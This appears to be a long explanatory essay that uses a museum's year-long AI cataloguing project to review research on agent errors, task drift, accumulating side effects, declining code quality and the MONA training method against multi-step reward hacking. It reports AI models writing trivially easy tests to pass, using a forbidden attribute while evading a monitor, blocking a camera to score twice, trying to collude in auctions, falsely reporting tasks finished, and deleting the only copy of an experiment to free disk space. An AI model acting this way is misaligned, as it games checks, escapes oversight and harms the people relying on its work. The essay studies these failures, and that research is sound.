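
Agents that made such a mistake failed the task in about 70 per cent of cases, and in 38.5 per cent they showed no sign of noticing it. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40 per cent after a wrong one. For command-line work, the figures were 5 and 58 per cent. This contradicts the assumption that bad weeks are independent and makes an early catch more valuable than the simple formula suggests, whether one mistake causes the next or a difficult stretch of work produces several in a row.

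About 84 per cent of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that was correct in itself. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent, which is slightly too strong, because the finished work could still fail a test. But somebody who looked only at the latest step would usually find nothing wrong. The faulty line in Ought's 41-player relay similarly went unnoticed while later players used the program.

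Whether an agent recovered from a mistake seemed to depend on the feedback it got from its environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 per cent of cases but solved the task 72 per cent of the time, since a failing test could expose what they had missed. Command-line agents noticed more often that something was wrong but solved only 19 per cent of tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe these comparisons as directional because the samples were small. If the pattern holds, giving the AI tests to run during the week may help more than having the registrar read its work more closely on Friday.

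An agent can pass a task's test after doing irreversible damage along the way, and a reviewer who looked only at the result would approve the work. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and went on to complete its task. Such cases were rare, with between 3 and 14 irreversible, destructive actions among more than a thousand solved runs.

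The researchers also tested whether AI judges could find the mistakes. Six leading models read complete runs, and the best identified the first mistake in 27 per cent of failed software runs and 32 per cent of failed command-line runs. Allowing an error of three steps either way raised the best scores to about half. These results are discouraging for a registrar who wants to use a second AI as her reviewer, especially since the judges could see how each run ended.

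Rahman and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that judges find it much easier to tell whether a run failed at all. On F1, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, the best scores were 69.9 for software and 88.2 for command-line work. A judge that declared every run a failure would have scored 67.5 and 85.7, because so many of the runs had failed. The best judge beat that baseline by a wide margin only on the biological tasks, which were much shorter, scoring 80.0 against 54.3. The judges also erred in opposite directions. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82 per cent of failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 per cent of failures.

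A much smaller model called Scout, which the researchers trained on the marked runs, did better at locating mistakes. They also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task, but not to stop an agent in the middle of a mistake. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, choosing this way raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent, a gain of seven or eight tasks. On software tasks it raised success from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent, though one of the agents in the comparison managed 76.8 on its own. The museum could copy the method by having the AI do a difficult week's work three times and keeping the best version, but it can't do that with a whole year's work.

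About 43 per cent of the failed runs had no identifiable first mistake. They went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions, so a reviewer checking for individual errors has no obvious point at which to object.

### Drifting away from the request

An agent can also do the wrong task well. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, call this silent semantic drift. The agent opens the wrong page or changes a setting that the user didn't mean. Each later action follows sensibly from the one before it, but the result isn't what the user asked for.

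The study covered small models that operate desktop programs and websites. In a sizeable share of the failed runs, the model ended by reporting that it had finished. Drift would lead to such reports, but they would also occur if the model had understood the request and carried it out badly, so the share doesn't measure drift precisely.

Checking every step with a stronger model would be expensive, and checking only at the end often catches errors too late. Wei and colleagues trained a simple monitor to recognise when the agent has completed a meaningful part of the task. A stronger model then receives the user's original request, the actions since the last successful check, and screenshots from both points. It checks whether the work is moving towards the goal and whether the screen shows what the user intended. If either answer is no, the stronger model takes over. A second monitor also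 brings in the stronger model when the agent seems stuck.

With both monitors, the system had about the same success rate as the stronger model working alone and cost up to 74.6 per cent less. Most of that saving presumably comes from the small model doing the routine steps. Wei and colleagues also report that checking at these moments worked better than checking at fixed intervals, which is more relevant to the museum.

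A review every Friday may not fall when the museum most needs one, such as the day the AI settles the list of makers' names or the day before it deletes the original scans. Computer tasks of a few dozen steps are weak evidence about a year of work, but the registrar could easily ask the AI to stop and call her before such decisions. She would also need to compare the work with what the museum originally wanted. If she compares it only with Monday's instruction, and that instruction has already drifted, she will approve work that is done well but isn't what the museum wanted.

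## Side effects too small for any weekly review

Suppose the registrar does compare each week's work with what the museum originally wanted, and she has good reasons for every approval. The year can still end badly because of side effects she knew about and thought too small to matter.

### Ten minutes a week

Each week the AI finds something in the old files that doesn't fit the catalogue, and it adds a special rule. Under one rule, the date on any gift from a certain family is the date of the gift, not of the object. Each rule takes up ten minutes of staff time a week, because the staff have to remember it when they edit records or answer questions from the public. The registrar objects only to changes that would take up more than an hour a week, so she approves every rule.

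After fifty-two weeks, the rules take up 520 minutes of staff time a week, which is more than a working day. They take 221 hours during that year and about 450 hours in every year after it. A limit of one hour per rule allows fifty-two rules to take up to 52 hours a week, more than a full-time job.

Side effects that only add up are the easiest kind to control. If the registrar had weighed the ten minutes each rule takes against its benefit and approved only the rules that were worth the time, the full set would have been too. The total grows too large because, under her limit, anything less than an hour counts as zero.

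Other side effects come from interactions between rules. Fifty-two rules make 1,326 pairs, and any pair might conflict. If another rule sorts ceramics by date, the family's eighteenth-century teapots will appear among the twentieth-century ones. Suppose one pair in ten conflicts and each conflict takes up five minutes a week. The conflicts then add about 11 hours a week, which is more than the rules take up by themselves. The last rule could conflict with fifty-one others, but it would add only about 35 minutes a week on average, so it would still pass the weekly review.

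The staff could remove a special rule in December, but they can't undo every small loss. Suppose the AI speeds up scanning by having them re-sort one donor's papers by type of object each week. The order in which a family kept its letters may show which letter belongs with which vase. Losing that order for one donor hardly matters, but by the end of the year the museum has lost it for fifty-two, and adding up the losses then would be too late because nobody can restore it.

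### What happens to software

Software provides the best measurements of this kind of decay, because researchers can save and examine every version of a program. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 36 problems, each divided into three to eight successive requests. An agent started each problem with an empty folder and extended its own code at each later request, with no memory of the earlier conversation. The requests described only what the program should do, so the agent had to choose the design, and it never saw the tests.

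One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the code's structure, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds everything around Python can do well on the first request but may have to rewrite much of its work later.

The researchers measured how far a program's logic had piled up in a few complicated functions, which are named blocks of code. They gave each function a weight:

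weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

*Erosion* is the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one run, the main function written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight requests. The function had seven options, and the model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each instead of one piece of code to handle them all. Each addition was small, like the museum's special rules.

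The share of solutions whose core features worked also fell, from 64.6 per cent at the start of a problem to 35.5 per cent at the end, while the cost of each request more than doubled. No agent completed every stage of any problem. But later requests may have been harder, and erosion had almost no correlation with passing the next set of tests (−0.018) and only a weak one with the cost of the next request (0.167). The length of the program predicted that cost much better (0.502). Orlanski and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the code became messier, but little evidence that this caused the failures.

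They also measured 473 open-source Python projects, where erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of the human projects whose histories they could follow, and it rose more slowly than in the agents' programs. The comparison is rough, because people had been maintaining many of those projects for years, and one saved change may involve far less work than one of the benchmark's requests.

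When the instructions asked for cleaner code by listing bad habits to avoid, average erosion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. In most cases, code written under those instructions started out cleaner but still deteriorated. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first request and the last.

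### Projects with people in charge

Nobody reviewed the agents' code between requests in SlopCodeBench. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied real projects, where developers could reject what the AI wrote. It compared month-to-month changes in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with changes in 1,380 matched projects that had not. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change among the adopters is the effect of Cursor.

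In the first month, projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 per cent on average, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42 per cent. Both increases lasted, but much of the rise came from having more code. After the researchers accounted for the size of each project and how fast it was growing, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9 per cent.

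In a second analysis, He and colleagues tested whether complexity slowed later work. They report that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by 64.5 per cent. This appears to be an arithmetic error. Their coefficient is −0.718 with both quantities on a logarithmic scale, so doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by 2 to the power −0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39 per cent. By the same calculation, the 42 per cent rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by 22 per cent. That reduction is substantial, but too small to explain the loss of a threefold gain. He and colleagues also doubted that complexity was the whole explanation, and suggested that many developers had become frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

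The researchers identified adopters by a configuration file, which shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much anyone used it. The effects on quality were larger in projects with signs of heavier use, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so the results describe older tools. Half the projects had at most three contributors, and such small teams may have reviewed little of the code. Still, the study followed real projects for several months after adoption, so it is closer to the museum's year than any of the benchmarks are.

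### When the earlier work still passes its tests

Neither study could separate the difficulty of a later task from the state of the code the AI inherited. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by giving agents the same task from two starting points. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, an agent worked once from the human developers' code and once from the code it had produced itself.

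Over 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers'. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When success also required all the earlier tests to pass, agents succeeded in 33.6 per cent of attempts on the developers' code and 19.6 per cent on their own.

Most of the damage came from ordinary bugs that tests could detect. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing an earlier test when the new task began, and the agent almost never fixed it. In the other 647 pairs, all the earlier tests still passed, and agents succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time on their own code and 54.3 per cent on the developers' code, a difference small enough to be chance. Agents found their own working code no harder to build on than the developers', even if its design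 was different.

This is encouraging for the museum, which could give its AI a growing set of tests and require all of them to pass every Friday. But three changes make only three pairs, far fewer than the 1,326 in a year of weekly changes, and the typical change in these projects was only 17 lines long. The next worker was also another agent rather than a person. A special rule can pass every test and still take the museum's staff ten minutes a week.

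### Why each step looks reasonable

Economists and philosophers described this pattern long before AI agents could write software. Kahn (1966) wrote about it in markets in *The tyranny of small decisions*. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he imagines a hundred consumers whose individual choices lead the market to a large outcome they might have voted against if asked. He writes that a consumer can suffer from "the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty".

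Living Economics, an educational website, illustrates this with transport. People who choose between driving, flying and taking the train compare the existing services. Nobody asks them whether they would rather have spent some of the road and air travel money on better railways. The site's remedy, taken from Kahn, is to offer the large alternatives as complete bundles. The registrar could do the same by asking the staff whether they want a catalogue with fifty-two special rules or a simpler one in which some records are less exact. They might choose the simpler one even though she approved each rule separately.

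Kahn's consumers are separate people, so none of them controls the total. The registrar makes all fifty-two choices herself, so her case is closer to the one in the philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 article, *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he can try out the settings and then decide whether to go up by one for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

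Each week the next setting feels the same to the self-torturer and pays more, so he prefers it. After a year he has $520,000 and is only at setting 52. But if he continues to setting 1,000, he will be in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be at zero again. His preferences are *intransitive*, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. Quinn thought most of us resemble him, and gave the example of eating in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013). A single extra mouthful is enjoyable and doesn't visibly change our weight, but a great many together do.

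One reply is that the man's preferences are irrational and he must revise at least one of them. Quinn's own solution was to let him keep his preferences but plan a reasonable stopping point before he starts. If he correctly anticipated what would happen when he made the plan, it still binds him when he reaches that point. But one more step still looks better to him then, and he has learned nothing that would justify either keeping the plan or dropping it.

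The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum defended stopping in a different way, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009). He thought a good theory should always recommend going up one setting if that is the only choice the man will ever face, but should allow or even require him to stop when the choice is one of a series. The right answer about a single step can therefore depend on whether more steps will follow, which a reviewer who looks at only one week doesn't know.

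The registrar's problem is easier in one respect, because she can measure the ten minutes each special rule takes per week and multiply by fifty-two. In January she might decide to spend at most two hours a week on special rules, which allows twelve. The thirteenth will look as reasonable as the twelfth, but she will have to refuse it or have the AI remove an older one. Quinn's puzzle applies more directly to side effects that nobody can perceive one at a time, such as a catalogue becoming slightly harder to understand with each new exception.

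### The European rule against splitting projects

Planning authorities have a similar problem with developments that are each too small to need an environmental assessment. A European directive of 1985 requires an assessment before the authorities consent to any project likely to have significant effects on the environment. For many kinds of project, governments may set thresholds to decide which ones to assess. Ireland set its thresholds by area, and the European Commission took it to court, citing cases like these:

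| Kind of work | Irish threshold | What happened below it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting forest | 70 hectares | Developers planted trees on Pettigo Plateau, a blanket bog of great scientific interest |
| Reclaiming land | 100 hectares | People cleared 59 sites in the Burren, a limestone landscape, covering 256 hectares in all |
| Extracting peat | 50 hectares | Work began at Clonfinane Bog in 1994 without an assessment and had passed 50 hectares by 1996 |

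The clearings in the Burren averaged just over four hectares each. Bulldozers levelled limestone pavement, and pasture replaced holy wells and ancient field systems, all without any assessment. Ireland replied that about 250 hectares was insignificant in an area of 30,000. It also argued that the Commission had not proved that anyone was abusing the thresholds, and that the cost of assessing very small bogs would stop families from cutting turf for their own use.

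In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland on forestry, land reclamation and peat. A government that sets a size threshold must also make sure people can't defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects. The Commission didn't have to wait for harm or prove abuse, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules. The ruling matters for the museum too, because small side effects can add up without anyone trying to get around the registrar's limit.

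The CJEU still allowed thresholds, and suggested that Ireland could have used several, depending on the nature and location of the work. But it held that even a small project may need an assessment if the site is sensitive or the change could be irreversible. At the museum, re-sorting a donor's papers would need a close review from the first week, while the first few special rules could be approved without one.

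The judgment doesn't prescribe a method for adding up small projects, but to apply it, someone has to at least keep a running total, because the 59th clearing looks no different from the first. They also have to compare the result with the landscape as it was before anyone started, because every change will look small if they compare each clearing only with what the previous one left.

Ireland already had a running total for forestry. Its 70-hectare limit counted neighbouring land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. Land planted earlier did not count, and several developers could plant a whole nature area between them if each stayed below the limit. The museum would create the same gaps if its total restarted every quarter or when the supplier switched to a new model.

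In another Irish case in 2008, the Court ruled that developers could not get approval through an assessment carried out after work had begun, and that authorities had to treat any related work as part of the project (Agence Europe, *Ireland found guilty of failing to fully transcribe environmental impact assessments directive*, 2008). For the registrar, this would mean updating the total before she approves a new rule, and including any programs and instructions the rule needs.

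### What a running total would cost

To track the total, the AI could keep a list of special rules with an estimate of the time each one takes. The registrar could spend five minutes on it every Friday, which adds up to only a little over four hours a year. She should limit the total time the rules take, not just the number of rules. Otherwise the AI could stay within a limit of twelve rules by packing several exceptions into one, much as Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to a single function.

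Conflicts between rules take more work to find. Checking every pair by hand would take about 44 hours over the year, at two minutes a pair. The AI could instead run all the rules together each week on a fixed set of records and report any wrong results. That would catch the misplaced teapots, but not two rules that work correctly but confuse the staff.

To compare with the starting point, the staff could time themselves in January on ten routine jobs, such as correcting a date or changing a donor's name, and repeat the test every three months. Each test would take half a day, or about two days a year in total. They would have to allow for the catalogue's growth, because 50,000 records need more upkeep than 5,000. In the Cursor projects, too, much of the increase in warnings came from the growth of the code.

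Acting on the total is likely to take the most time. Programmers call it *refactoring* when they reorganise code without changing what it does. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer, Steinberger, who spends about 20 per cent of his time on refactoring even though agents do all of it. If the museum's AI needed the same share of its year, it would spend about ten weeks on work that the registrar would also have to review.

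She would also need to check whether the AI had simplified anything. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) cites large studies in which agents refactoring code mostly made superficial edits, such as renaming variables, and seldom made the structural changes that fix a poor design. The museum's AI could spend a week giving fifty-two special rules clearer names without reducing the number the staff have to remember.

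An option that takes less effort is a *quality gate*, which rejects new work that falls below a set standard but leaves old work alone. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) recommends combining a gate, to prevent further decline, with refactoring, to improve what is already there. With only a gate, the worst parts may stay bad for years and limit everything that has to work with them. If repairs are mixed into ordinary tasks, however, a reviewer who asked for one small change may also receive dozens of unrelated ones.

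Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the museum will use the catalogue. If the registrar stops at twelve rules, they will take up 91 hours of staff time in the first year instead of 221, and 104 hours in each later year instead of about 450. She has to weigh that saving against the work of the clean-up and the value the other forty rules would have had. Ten weeks of refactoring may take more time than it saves if the museum will replace the catalogue in a year, but it is more likely to save time overall if the staff expect to maintain the catalogue for a decade.

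These figures assume somebody has measured the ten minutes. The AI doesn't work under the rules itself, so its estimates may be wrong, and a busy assistant may not notice a delay that small. The registrar could ask the staff to spend one week each quarter noting the time they lose, but they can only record problems they recognise. The disordered letters would not appear on their list until somebody needed to know which vase a letter described.

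## What an AI learns when it is trained on one week at a time

Tests, handoff files and running totals work better if the AI isn't trying to get round them. Whether it tries depends partly on what its developer rewarded during training.

### How a score in week 9 rewards a choice in week 3

Suppose a developer trains an AI on thousands of practice catalogues, and a reviewer scores each week's work out of ten. In week 3 the AI writes the program that will check later records. It can write a thorough program or one that skips the date field. In week 9 it has to enter dates, but many of the cards have none. The thorough program rejects guessed dates, so the AI leaves gaps and loses marks, whereas the weaker program accepts them and the batch looks complete.

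| | Thorough program | Weak program |
|---|---|---|
| Score in week 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Score in week 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 17 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the AI to raise the total, and the AI doesn't have to think of the trick first. In some practice projects it will write a weak program by chance, and those projects will tend to score well in week 9. The algorithm then makes the choices that came before the high score a little more likely, including the choice of program. After enough projects the AI writes weak programs regularly, even though the reviewer gave each one a lower mark than a thorough program would have earned.

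Stricter marking in week 3 may not be enough to prevent this. If the reviewer gave the weak program only 5, its total would still be higher, at 15 against 14. Feedback on every step worked well in the mathematics experiments, but it doesn't by itself stop multi-step reward hacking, because the algorithm can still trade a small loss in one step for a larger gain in another.

Short-sighted training compares only the 8 and the 7, so it favours the thorough program. But in week 2 it would also compare 3,000 imported records with 1,000 and favour the quick data format, which leads to ten weeks of repairs, so the developer needs some other way to reward groundwork.

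### Short-sighted training with foresight approval

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed combining short-sighted training with foresight approval. They called the method MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and published it later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

Write s for the state of the project at the start of a step, a for the action the AI takes, and r for the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

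r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

where later rewards may carry a discount. Purely short-sighted training drops the second term and maximises r(s, a) alone. MONA maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the reward for what the step itself achieved, and rᴬ is the foresight approval. In ordinary training, the AI learns an action's long-run value from rewards that arrive later. MONA replaces those later rewards with a person's prediction.

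If the reviewer's predictions were perfect, MONA would find the best policy. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result for imperfect predictions. Suppose the reviewer's approval of a step equals the result she could expect if a certain expert took over the project afterwards. An AI that fully optimises the MONA objective will then do at least as well as that expert, as measured by the original reward, so it can improve on an AI that only copies the expert.

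The developer doesn't need a new training algorithm. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, the researchers recorded a run, cut it into single steps, added the approval to each step's reward, and trained on each step as if it were a complete task.

Theorem 3.1 describes what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. Its proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. In ordinary training, the choice of program in week 3 affects the catalogue in week 4, which affects the catalogue in week 5, and so on to the rewards of week 52. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only week 3's rewards count for week 3, so the agent has an incentive to control only the state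 it produces that week and the two parts of that week's reward.

One of those parts is the approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make the reviewer think well of its action, for example by exaggerating how thorough the program is. But it would gain nothing in week 3 from making her easier to fool in week 9. The theorem also assumes that she gives her approval before the later weeks happen. If she waits to see them, they affect her approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control them.

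### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. Two of them, each with only two steps, used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each comparison, ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, but only ordinary training also counted reward from the second step toward the first.

One task was test-driven development, in which a programmer writes tests before the code that must pass them. The model first wrote ten tests for a small programming problem. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The model then wrote the code and was scored mainly on how many of its own tests the code passed. A full score for the code was worth ten times as much as a full score for the tests.

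Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code then returned the list unchanged, which passed all ten. The measured score rose, but the true score, from a separate set of good tests, was low. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the true score higher, because the model wrote code that sorted the list. It had also tried easy tests during training, but it received no reward for them in the first step.

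Neither method rewarded varied tests in the first step, so a reward for coverage can't be why the model trained with MONA covered the problem well. More likely, the model already tended to write fairly varied tests, and ordinary training discouraged that.

In the other language-model task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was meant to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. Ordinary training taught the model to use nationality without alerting the monitor. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on the applications, which sharply reduced the model's score. The same change made little difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without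 using nationality.

These results show that the effect can occur in language models, but a year of work involves far more than two steps. The researchers also designed the tasks to make reward hacking likely and easy to see. In the programming task, they told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved the problems too well for training to improve it. In another task, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, with no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of colluding but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

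To study longer tasks, the researchers used a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent has up to 50 moves to push boxes into a hole and earns a point for each box. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box and stop, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. To set the foresight approval, the researchers calculated how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position.

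The researchers varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of moves ahead that rewards count. With a horizon of one move, the setting MONA uses, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent with a horizon of one failed more often, but at each noise level they tried, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizon. That is encouraging for a reviewer with imperfect foresight, although the right horizon is easier to find in a game where researchers can count how often the agent blocks the camera.

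Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. This shows that MONA can correct an agent that already uses the trick, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repackaged the code for this game and checked the published comparison against the original team's released data. In those data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. This confirms the analysis but does not independently repeat the training.

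Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One model estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it would lead to cheating, and the approval was the difference between them. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The rest of the time it did neither, so it may have avoided cheating only because it hadn't learned to do much. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, which lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The approval also relied on a model that had learned to recognise cheating in this game, and a museum would have no such model for a trick that nobody had thought of.

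### When the reviewer waits to see what happens

A reviewer who struggles to predict the value of a week's work might prefer to judge it by its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. After the model wrote a summary, a separate copy that was no longer learning made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the summary. Training was still short-sighted, but the reward hacking came back, as the model learned to write summaries that led the other copy to use nationality without being told to.

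The paper therefore ranks ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes, from roughly the safest to the least safe. The examples below apply this ranking to the museum.

| How the registrar decides her approval | What the AI can earn reward for |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the catalogue herself from here | Work that would help her own plan |
| She predicts how useful the work will be if the AI continues | Work whose use she can see |
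| She asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Work whose use the forecaster can see, including tricks it notices but doesn't report |
| She finishes the catalogue herself in a simulation and scores the result | Also, nudging her into completing a trick without realising it |
| The AI finishes the catalogue in a simulation | Almost any trick that works in the simulation |
| She waits for the real catalogue | Any trick that ordinary training would reward |

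Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to often be the right choice, since judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out. The mathematics research labels each step automatically, based on how often a model can reach the right answer from it. Those labels are much nearer the bottom of the table.

If the registrar waited until December to rate all fifty-two weeks, her ratings would probably be more accurate, and she would mark down the quick data format. But if the guessed dates had fooled her, she would also give the weak checking program from week 3 some of the credit for a catalogue that looked complete.

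On Friday, the registrar can inspect the week's new records before she rates them, but she shouldn't wait to see what the AI does with them. In a discussion of the method, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, said he would probably let the reviewer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, because this seemed safe and should prevent silly mistakes.

### How long a step should be

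MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Short-sighted training had no effect on this trick, which the researchers discouraged with a penalty for long code. They argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than tricks spread over several steps, if the steps are short enough for somebody to judge.

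They advise designers to make each step as large as reviewers can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than a step in which the AI could do unacceptable harm. At the museum, a week of transcription might meet both conditions, because the registrar can compare the records with the cards. Deleting the original scans would fail the second condition, even if it took only ten seconds.

The museum week could also contain thousands of steps, as the paper defines them. A step ends whenever the AI receives a reward or a response it could react to, and an AI working at a computer gets a response every time it runs a program. If the developer gave one reward on Friday and passed it back through all those steps, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning within the week. The AI could learn to write a weak checking program on Tuesday because that helps with guesses on Thursday. Shah points out that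 developers train on short stretches of activity, but an AI could still learn any trick that fits inside one.

In one version of the camera game, the researchers set whether the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned to cheat. The researchers could choose a safe horizon because they knew how many boxes were needed. A developer would have to guess how many actions the shortest harmful trick takes, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess.

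### Good strategies that nobody approves

When training relies on a reviewer's foresight, the AI doesn't learn good strategies whose value she can't see. The paper's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A reviewer who rated each move by her own foresight would have marked it down. At the museum, the AI might find that transcribing the cards in a strange order would make matching makers' names much easier in the autumn. If the registrar saw no point in the order, the AI would learn to drop it.

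The AI could explain its reasons before the reviewer gave her rating, and she might then approve of a strategy she would never have thought of. But she would also be rewarding persuasive explanations as well as good strategies, which makes reward hacking within a single step more likely.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers should first improve monitoring, since people can still find and correct most reward hacking before it does serious harm. However, they warn against using a weak monitor's verdicts as reward in ordinary training, which they compare to using a weak antibiotic that leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The system may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, as the model did with the loan applications.

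### Whether short-sighted training makes a difference

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted in 2020 that the benefits of short-sighted training justified this drawback. He argued first that it makes the reviewer's job much harder. AlphaGo's developers needed only to recognise a won game to train it in the ordinary way, but training it by approval would have required them to understand the merits of each move, which he thought would have delayed it by years or decades. Similarly, someone can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacts than from the draft.

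He also argued that the safety benefit was unclear, because any short-sighted training has an equivalent that isn't short-sighted. Let M be the approval for an action. Define an ordinary reward as

R = M(this action) − γ × M(best action in the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that plans ahead to maximise R will make exactly the same choices as one that maximises M a step at a time. Suppose there is no discounting, the registrar gives this week's action 8, and she would give next week's best action 9. Then R is 8 − 9 = −1. The planning agent adds the 9 it can expect from next week onwards and gets 8 again.

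So the ideal behaviour is the same under both kinds of training. Ngo concluded that short-sighted training doesn't inherently prevent long-term planning. If the registrar's approval in March depends on what will happen in August, an AI has to consider August to predict her approval.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that this argument would also apply to an agent whose actions were scored at random. The same formula would convert those scores into an ordinary reward, but nobody would expect the agent to seek power. Whether approval is safe depends on how the reviewer decides what to approve.

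In reply, Shah agreed with Ngo that short-sighted training is unlikely to produce short-sighted thinking. But he argued that a small error in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring outcome, because the agent searches for any route to a high total, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent that earned points along the course kept circling to collect them and never finished the race. A person rating each action would not have approved of turning back to collect more points.

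Ngo answered that approval can go wrong in the same way if the reviewer is good enough to train a capable agent. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the reviewer has to imagine the rest of the book, and if she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence her. If she can't imagine it in that much detail, she also can't approve other plans that depend on detail, such as making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it. Shah thought that other AIs could help the reviewer stay ahead of the agent, and that people can judge many actions without working out all their consequences.

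MONA's experiments settle part of this by showing that passing reward back between steps taught the model to cheat, while training on the same imperfect scores without passing reward back avoided the cheating. They don't refute Ngo's equivalence, because his formula changes the scores when it changes the training method. They also don't address his worry about what is lost when reward isn't passed back, since a small programming problem or a game on sixteen squares requires very little foresight. Ngo had suggested that a reviewer could wait to see each action's results before rating it, but warned that this would make manipulation easier. The loan experiment with simulated outcomes supports his warning.

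### Whether a reviewer could know enough

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, criticised a similar proposal, called process-based supervision, in 2023. Shah later confirmed that it was the same idea as MONA. Byrnes agreed that it would solve the intended problem, in which an AI gets away with small harmful actions, earns reward for them and gradually becomes bolder. His main doubt was whether an AI trained this way could get anything important done.

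He asks us to imagine an employee who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end as soon as she presses "Send", and that her boss will then judge her on that email alone. She has no interest in whether anyone replies, though she isn't lazy or disloyal in any familiar way. To get useful work from her, the boss would have to recognise which email would help the project.

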